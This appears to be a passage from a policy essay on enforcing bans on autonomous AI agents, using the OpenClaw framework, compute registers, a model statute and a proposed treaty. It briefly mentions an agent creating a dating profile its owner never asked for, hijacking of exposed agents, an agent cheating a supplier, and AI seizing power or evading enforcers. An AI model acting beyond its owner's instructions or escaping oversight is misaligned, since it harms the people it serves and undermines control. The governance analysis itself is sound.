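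The agent could sort email, manage a calendar, run scripts and browse the web. Fortune (2026) reports that it also solved problems Steinberger had not programmed it for, such as transcribing voice messages. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an agent to explore its abilities and join websites meant for agents. He later found it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches.

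Its independence was limited, however. 字母榜's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), a Chinese technology column, says that early versions failed when their working text grew too long, so users had to explain the background again every few days. The hobbyist's six weeks of shopkeeping would have been difficult with those versions.

### What went wrong

Security was the main problem. Researchers and users filed 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). One recurring mistake was to decide whose messages the agent should obey by checking sender details that a stranger could change. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes another flaw, in which the software took a server address from a web link and connected to it without asking the owner.

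Steinberger designed OpenClaw to run privately on its owner's device. But *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites checks from late March that found about 500,000 copies exposed to the internet. Attackers could take over at least 15,000 of them by known methods. Some owners had exposed their agents deliberately, while others had misconfigured the software.

In March, China restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several of its local governments announced support for businesses built around it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing its own version internally. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw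 AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

Anthropic, by contrast, changed its terms in February to stop people using Claude subscriptions in outside tools such as OpenClaw. From 4 April, subscriptions no longer covered that use, though people could still buy extra usage or pay for each request. Most OpenClaw users had been running it on Claude, according to 字母榜, and their costs multiplied.

Weekly downloads peaked at more than 1.5 million in mid-March and were back to their pre-boom level by the end of August. The peak came before Anthropic's April change, so that change cannot explain the whole decline. Rivals such as Hermes Agent were also easier to install.

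Development continued anyway. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, credits 933 contributors with the version released on 30 August, which simplified installation and improved the agent's memory. The agent can also turn methods from finished tasks into reusable skills. The project was still publishing releases in October, and by its first anniversary in November it was seeking business customers, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

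OpenClaw shows that a huge number of people will connect a strong model to their own accounts and let it act, even when experts warn them about the risks. It is not evidence that they can assemble agents with the capabilities a ban would forbid, because sorting email and screening dating matches fall far short of expert work across a broad range of fields. Most of these people also relied on a company's model, which gave the company some control that it would not have over someone running an open-weight model at home.

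### What could an enforcer see?

Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw. People can star the project on GitHub without installing it, and one person can run several copies. Downloads are also an unreliable count, because the project released 106 versions in 230 days and each update could add another download for the same user. An enforcer would therefore learn more from the businesses that an agent depends on.

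A model provider is best placed to notice an agent. It receives every request, knows which account is paying and could recognise the standard instructions of a well-known scaffold. It can also act quickly, as Anthropic did. But if the hobbyist's planner used one company's model and its checkers used another's, each provider would see only part of the work. And if a provider closes a customer's account, the customer can connect a different model, since OpenClaw works with several providers and with models on the user's own computer.

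Cloud hosts know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but usually not what the customer is computing. Code repositories record which accounts publish and copy a scaffold. GitHub could remove OpenClaw and its 81,000 forks from its site, but not from people's computers. A payment service can see a hobbyist's payments for chips and an agent's payments to suppliers, but an agent's purchases look much like its owner's.

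The table shows how much of this would survive if the hobbyist moved a capped open-weight model onto a computer at home.

| Point of contact | When the hobbyist rents a model or chips | When an open-weight model runs on owned hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every request and the paying account | Nothing |
| Cloud host | The customer, the chips and the hours | Nothing |
| Code or model repository | Accounts that publish or copy files | The same, but one download is enough |
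| Payment service | Rental fees and the agent's own purchases | The agent's own purchases |
| Chip seller | A sale to the cloud host | One sale to the hobbyist, or none if the chips are second-hand |

When a hobbyist runs the agent at home, the two businesses that could have watched it continuously are no longer involved. The repository and the chip seller each deal with the hobbyist once, probably before the agent exists. Only the payment service stays involved, because a shopkeeping agent has to do business with the outside world wherever its model runs. An agent that only wrote software or surveyed soil research would not need a payment card.

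An enforcer could also scan the internet for agents, as the March checks did when they found half a million copies of OpenClaw. A scan shows an agent's address and software, but not how capable it is, and it mainly finds agents whose owners left them exposed. OpenClaw 2.0 blocks any setup that would put an agent on the public internet without a login, according to 字母榜, so this protection for owners will also make home agents harder for officials to find.

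### Compute registers and private homes

Under section 12 of ControlAI's British draft, the Home Secretary chooses which suppliers of AI computing to regulate, and must give priority to those with a significant share of the national supply. Regulated suppliers keep the customer registers, which officials can ask to see, and send in regular returns that name only customers whose share of the supplier's capacity exceeds a set proportion. If a supplier had 100,000 chips, the hobbyist's six would be 0.006% of its capacity, and even 200 would be 0.2%. The hobbyist would be in the register but probably not in the returns.

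Every supplier must report any use of its computing that it knows or suspects is for an offence, and this is the only duty on smaller suppliers that the Home Secretary has not designated. The government must publish guidance on what should arouse suspicion. The duty resembles that of banks to report suspected money laundering. The duty would help if a customer boasted about building a forbidden agent, but a small host that never looks at its customers' work will rarely suspect anything.

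The draft's definition of computing also leaves gaps, because it covers only chips and systems "designed or configured primarily" for AI work. A person who uses OpenClaw with Claude needs only a laptop, since the model runs on Anthropic's computers. A register of chip customers might therefore list Anthropic but nobody who uses its models, unless a court decided that selling access to a model counts as supplying computing. A shop that sells graphics cards for games would probably have no duties under the draft, even though some open-weight models run on those cards.

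Under section 25, inspectors may inspect people and premises with duties under the monitoring rules, or where the Home Secretary has reasonable grounds to suspect unlawful development or automated AI research. Suspicion that somebody is merely operating a superintelligence would not be enough, because the section does not list that offence. Inspectors may not enter premises that people use "wholly or mainly as a private dwelling", so they could not enter a hobbyist's home but could enter a rented office.

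Inspectors may still have some power over an agent in a private home. For an authorised inspection, they can require a person to give access to an AI system and let officials test it, and the draft doesn't limit that power to premises they can enter. Read literally, this means they could demand remote access to the agent without entering the home. If one of the agent's precursor skills posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could also use an emergency direction to order the hobbyist to stop using the agent for up to six months, even if the hobbyist had broken no law. Ignoring the inspectors' demand or the emergency direction could lead to two years in prison. Police could separately ask a magistrate for a warrant to search the home, as they can for other serious offences.

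These powers depend on somebody first learning that the agent exists, most likely from another person. The draft promises protection for whistle-blowers and reduced liability for offenders who give useful information about others before coming under investigation. OpenClaw's contributors worked together on a public site, where many people could have reported them, but the hobbyist works alone and would be almost impossible to find after taking the scaffold down and saying nothing.

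### Does a ban that misses hobbyists fail?

One view is that missing people who assemble agents at home would matter, because a single dangerous agent is enough to cause the harm the ban exists to prevent. The best evidence comes from hacking, since many individuals could afford to run the open-weight model's attacks on Firefox. If a ban drove out companies, the remaining agents would also be run by people with no security staff, and OpenClaw's record suggests that attackers would take over some of them.

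The opposing view is that the real danger comes from large, well-funded assemblies, whose data centres officials can find. A ban would also deter companies from selling agents, investors from funding them and publishers from releasing the software. On this view, a few thousand hobbyists are tolerable, just as Britain's ban on psychoactive substances was worthwhile because it closed shops, even though street dealers kept selling.

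OpenClaw gives this second argument considerable support, because visible organisations shaped the project almost from the start. Steinberger dropped the name Clawdbot after Anthropic complained that it infringed a trademark, so the publisher of a popular scaffold is easy to find and may well respond to legal pressure. The project's server fees ran up to $10,000 a month, according to Fortune. Steinberger said he moved to OpenAI partly because an agent simple enough for his mother to use would need the latest models and research. AI.com advertised its own easy version of OpenClaw during the Super Bowl. A ban with long prison sentences would probably have stopped the advertisement and the sponsorship, and might have deterred most of the 933 contributors.

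Copies of the scaffold that people already had would keep working, but fewer people would repair them or connect them to new models. Deterring publishers would therefore probably slow the improvement of home agents more than it would reduce their number. The slowdown might be temporary if models become good enough to maintain the scaffold themselves.

Large assemblies are also not always visible to the authorities. *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (Cawley, 2026) reports that he spent this in a single month, at OpenAI's expense. An outside provider would certainly notice a customer spending that much, but Steinberger's provider was also his employer. Someone could also build a large assembly out of small ones. An attacker who took over the 15,000 vulnerable copies of OpenClaw would control 15,000 agents without renting chips or raising money, although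 the owners and their model providers might soon notice the extra use.

### Six chips or six thousand?

The disagreement is partly about how much more an assembly can do as it grows, which researchers could measure. They could run the same open-weight model in the same scaffold on 6, 60, 600 and 6,000 chips, and give each assembly the tasks that worry the ban's supporters, such as breaking into a defended network or making enough money to rent more chips. They would need to record the success rate and the time taken, because work that keeps 6,000 chips busy for a day would take six chips 1,000 days, even if it divided perfectly.

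If agents running on six chips succeeded almost as often as those running on 6,000, and soon enough to matter, a ban that didn't reach hobbyists would leave much of the danger in place. If agents succeeded only with 600 chips or more, the British draft's focus on large suppliers would be about right. The answer could easily differ between tasks. Finding one flaw in a browser may take only a few good attempts, while disrupting thousands of organisations at once takes many agents. Kim and colleagues' results for teams give reason to doubt that size always helps, but their teams were small and had no extra computing power.

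Researchers would also need to know how much of the world's agent computing belongs to small users, and whether their agents work together. Half a million home agents that each sort one person's email are no more dangerous together than separately. If they began to trade services and pass work to each other, they could form the kind of network that Tomašev and colleagues describe, and a register of large customers would not show it.

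Any result would need rechecking, because running costs are falling by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. If the number of chips needed fell at the same rate, a task that took 6,000 chips when Parliament passed the ban would take six about three or four years later.

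## What wording and what supporting rules would a ban need?

Most of the proposed bills classify a system by what it could do unsupervised, so they may also cover an agent whose owner supervises it closely. To cover the hobbyist's agent but spare ordinary assistants, a drafter could define the agent by its ability and make it a crime only to run it unsupervised, or to make or supply it for unsupervised use. A model clause of this kind might have seven subsections, with placeholder numbers for a legislature to replace.

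### Defining the agent

> (1) A *covered agent* is a system that can finish projects that would take an expert a working week, to an expert's standard and without meaningful human direction, in at least 15 of the 20 fields in Schedule 1. A system that a person can readily make capable of this is also a covered agent.
>
> (2) A *system* is one or more AI models and any software, equipment and accounts that a person uses with them, or holds for that use, together or separately. Software that automatically fetches a model counts as including it.

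The neutral label "covered agent" avoids the ordinary-meaning argument that helped Carol Anne Bond. Schedule 1 would list fields such as accounting, software, law and biology. An agent would be covered only if it reached an expert's standard in each of 15 fields, so a very high score in mathematics couldn't make up for failing in accounting.

Subsection (2) treats the hobbyist's twenty copies, database, browser and payment card as one system, even if they are on different computers. The words "together or separately" come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The phrase "holds for that use" excludes an unrelated browser or bank account. The wording does not cover a patchwork AGI, because no single person uses all the parts. A drafter could extend it to agents that different people have connected, but then a bookkeeper whose agent answered one message from the network might be running part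 of a covered agent.

> (3) To decide whether a person can *readily* make a system capable, a court must weigh the time, skill, equipment and money needed, and whether the missing parts are free or for hire. Connecting a model to the scaffold in Schedule 2 always counts as readily making a system capable. Work that costs more than $20,000 never does.
>
> (4) A pass in the official test in Schedule 3 is evidence that a system is a covered agent, and a fail is evidence that it is not. Neither is conclusive.

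Judge O'Connor objected to the gun-kit rule partly because it listed factors without thresholds. Subsection (3) sets a fixed threshold at each end, so courts only have to decide the cases in between. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse any job longer than an hour, and users can undo this with $50 of retraining. Like the plastic tabs on Polymer80's unfinished pistol frame, the refusal is easy to remove, so a court would probably find the model readily convertible. Legislators would have to lower the $20,000 limit regularly, because the same money buys more AI performance every year.

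The official test counts only as evidence, because its result depends on the setup and the sample of tasks. Treating it as evidence also means that a developer can't make an agent legal by designing it to fail the published tasks. A police laboratory could improve a seized agent before testing it, but only as far as the word "readily" allows.

### Defining the crime

> (5) A person commits an offence by running a covered agent without meaningful human direction, or by making or supplying one for that use, if the person knows what the system can do or recklessly ignores a serious risk that it can do it.
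>
> (6) Direction is meaningful only if somebody who understands the work decides the important steps, or watches closely enough to stop them. Approving requests without considering them does not count.
>
> (7) This section does not apply to (a) research that a person registers in advance and carries out without real customers or money, or (b) an agent that its supplier limits to narrow tasks in a way that users cannot readily undo.

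Subsection (5) does not cover possession, so people can keep a strong open-weight model for uses such as translating letters, even if a simple scaffold would turn it into a covered agent. The defendant must know about the agent's abilities, or about a serious risk that it has them, but need not know that the law forbids running it unsupervised. Including awareness of a serious risk, or recklessness, covers people who suspect the agent has these abilities and avoid testing it.

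Under subsection (6), close watching counts as well as approval, because experienced users often rely on watching. The subsection also depends on what the person actually did, which a court can check in the logs.

This approach is seriously limited because it would still allow people to make the most dangerous systems for supervised use. Aguirre and the sponsors of the bills want to keep those systems from existing at all, and an agent that could overpower a government might act without anyone's approval. The law would need a second ban that prohibits making such systems even for supervised use. The British draft's test of power over the state would suit that ban better than a test of generality.

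### Five cases

The table applies the clause to five cases.

| Case | Is it a covered agent? | Has anybody committed the offence? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capped model alone | Yes, if it passes in the Schedule 2 scaffold | Only someone who supplies it for unsupervised use | Too little: the model can spread freely |
| A scaffold published without a model | No | No | Too little: a stranger can add a model in an afternoon |
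| A commercial coding agent that works for days | Yes, if it can also do expert work in enough other fields | Yes, if customers leave it unsupervised | Too much: it could outlaw a useful product |
| The hobbyist's agent | Yes, if it matches experts as broadly as assumed | Yes | Too much: it has harmed nobody |
| The hobbyist's agent with a person approving each step | Yes | Only if the person does not consider the requests | Too little: one edit removes the approval |

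A developer who publishes a model for general use commits no offence, whatever other people build with it. To convict the developer, a prosecutor would need evidence such as an advertisement for "employees that never need a manager". Legislators could broaden "supply" to cover every strong open-weight model, but that would ban publishing them. If that is the aim, a separate rule on releasing weights would be clearer.

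The scaffold would count as a system if the hobbyist included a script that downloaded a model, but not if the instructions told users to download one themselves. A rule against all such scaffolds would cover OpenClaw and LangGraph. A ban modelled on the copyright law used against DeCSS would be narrower, but many developers could truthfully call their scaffolds general-purpose.

Coding agents are the hardest case for the narrow-tool exemption. A company may sell one only for writing software, but the underlying model can also answer questions about law and biology, and an agent that can write programs can write one that keeps accounts. The company could use the exemption only if its servers blocked other kinds of work. Otherwise, a customer might commit a crime by leaving the agent running over a weekend. Legislators could exempt licensed companies and their customers, but the law would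 then regulate businesses through licenses and ban the agents for everyone else.

The hobbyist's Sunday checks are not close supervision, and the logs would help prove knowledge. But the agent has worked in only three fields, so the prosecutor would have to rely on the official test for at least twelve more. The case might fail if the hobbyist built the agent today, because none of the models that Epoch AI recently tried on its own staff's work met Epoch's standard for an employee.

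If a person approves each step, the clause limits how fast the agent can work. Twenty copies that each make one request a minute produce 28,800 requests a day. A person who spent a minute on each could review 480 in an eight-hour day, or one in sixty. The hobbyist would have to slow the agent down or approve larger steps, such as a week's purchasing plan. A court would then have to decide which steps were important, and whether the hobbyist knew enough about soil research to direct that part of the work.

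### Can a law define superintelligence at all?

Some critics think no wording would solve these problems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, defended the idea against Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

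Ball argued that a law has to define what it bans, and that a definition of superintelligence would also cover systems people want. Ball imagined an AI that has solved the open problems of mathematics, accelerated several sciences, and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and expected such a system to exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. The Sanders–Casar bill supports this objection because its forbidden precursor traits include the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Any chatbot that can bluff at poker has that capacity.

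Ball also argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so a ban would give a monopoly to whichever group had permission to build one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that experts disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. These properties will probably appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. Even Aguirre concedes that "by no extant definition will everyone agree" on whether AGI exists.

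Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes a ban mainly for other reasons. In a statement on the Sanders–Casar bill, Castro argued that advanced AI already brings benefits, that many of the worst risks are speculative and that China would not stop (ITIF, 2026). Castro prefers incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems (ITIF, 2025). An audit law would have a similar problem because it would have to define "high-risk", but a company wrongly covered by the definition would face an audit instead of prison.

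Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. A company would instead have to persuade independent experts that its system was safe enough. Tegmark compared this to nuclear power, saying that a company must show that its reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years before building it. Tegmark also said the institute had kept its statement vague to build political support before experts worked out the details. Ball answered that aviation regulators check specific claims about engines and other parts, but that it is hard to say what the equivalent claims would be for a general AI. Ball added that a regulator with such a broad task might block useful systems because they threatened jobs.

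Tegmark's proposal could work for companies that apply for approval, but the law would still have to specify who must apply. Tegmark suggested requiring approval for any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", which is vaguer than most of the definitions it would replace. The hobbyist would probably never apply, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the agent needed approval.

Ball's objection is strong against a ban on ability itself but weaker against the model clause, because scientists could still use Ball's imagined system under supervision. But they would lose something if much of the system's value came from working unsupervised for weeks.

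Tegmark and Ball came closest to agreeing on a much narrower question, whether a system would seize power. Tegmark would be happy to start with a single rule requiring companies to make a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. Ball would not support having the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he was not worried about how such votes would turn out. A law limited to the risk of a takeover would resemble the British draft.

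### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate companies instead of models. The law would cover any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier AI. Regulators could examine how each firm protects secret algorithms or guards against sabotage by its own staff, as well as what its models can do.

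This avoids many arguments about counting compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047. They also ask whether a regulator should count failed training runs, or the computation used to generate training data. Aguirre's accounting rules settle some of this by counting data preparation and leaving out trials that people discard. But they stop tracing earlier computation wherever a person has significantly changed the input. If GPT-5.5 wrote the hobbyist's scaffold, the hobbyist might be able to remove GPT-5.5's training from the total by rewriting part of the scaffold.

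A spending threshold would not cover the hobbyist. It could cover the company that trained the hobbyist's model, but an American law might have little power over a foreign developer such as DeepSeek. Legislators can combine entity-based regulation with other kinds, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose it as the only kind. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a draft federal law lists definitions of both "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

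### Liability for harm

Aguirre would impose strict liability for harm caused by highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems. The people responsible would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care, as the law already requires for explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible party, and the parties would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

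Suppose the hobbyist's agent cheats a supplier out of $50,000. The supplier could sue without proving that anyone had been careless, and might collect from the model's developer if the hobbyist had no money. The prospect of such claims might discourage developers from publishing weights. Unlike a criminal ban, liability doesn't depend on someone finding the agent before it does damage. But it is uncertain whether the rules would cover the hobbyist, because Aguirre aims them at people who create, provide or host models, not at end users, and the hobbyist arguably belongs to both groups.

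Aguirre also proposes safe harbours, conditions that restore ordinary fault-based liability. One protects models trained and run below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. The highest threshold this allows is 10^26 FLOP in training and 10^19 FLOP per second in use. Twenty copies of the smaller model that the hobbyist could have chosen, trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, would fall below both limits if their shared training is counted only once. The safe harbour would therefore protect agents that people assemble from capped models. Lawmakers could fix this by denying the safe harbour to any covered agent.

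Liability can't deal with the largest harms. Ball, who generally prefers liability to regulation in advance, accepted that the damages from a pandemic made with AI would bankrupt OpenAI without fully compensating the victims. Aguirre also considers liability the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks to the public.

### Duties on providers and hosts

The model clause lets people publish strong models freely, so it would need a companion rule for developers. The rule could require them to test each strong model in the Schedule 2 scaffold and to get permission before releasing the weights of any that passed. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill already requires developers to disclose information before deployment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, welcomes that duty in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025)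 but points out that it would not cover training and use inside the company. Under the current bill, a developer could run thousands of agents on its own research before disclosing anything.

Hosts could have duties too, and Aguirre would enforce some of them through the chips. A chip could stop after a set amount of computation until a remote authority renewed its permission, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Aguirre's example requires regular permission for connected clusters that can reach 10^18 FLOP per second, which takes about 1,000 H100 chips. Even the hobbyist's largest setup, with 200 chips, would be a fifth of that size.

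Regulators could also limit each customer's total running compute across all hosts. If the hosts shared records, this would stop someone from building a huge fleet out of many small rentals. But a limit low enough to affect a hobbyist with six chips would also affect many small businesses.

### MIRI's draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies the low cap on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

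MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. This would keep companies from avoiding a limit on pretraining by doing more training afterwards. The agreement also invites exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

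Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4×10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded it. New models under this cap would at first be much weaker than the hobbyist's. But if efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, then in five years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 10^26 does now.

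The treaty therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Officials would check compliance through interviews and whistle-blowers, among other methods. They would also have to decide whether designing a better scaffold counts as forbidden research, so the problem of definition remains.

To enforce the compute limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive chips. But a run of 10^24 FLOP needs far fewer. By Aguirre's figures, 200 H100s could complete one in about two months at full efficiency. Inspectors would therefore have to watch clusters as small as the hobbyist's largest setup.

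The treaty would let people keep using current AI, so the hobbyist could probably keep running a model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty took effect. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. Each strong open-weight model released since then is another component that people could keep using in their agents under the treaty.
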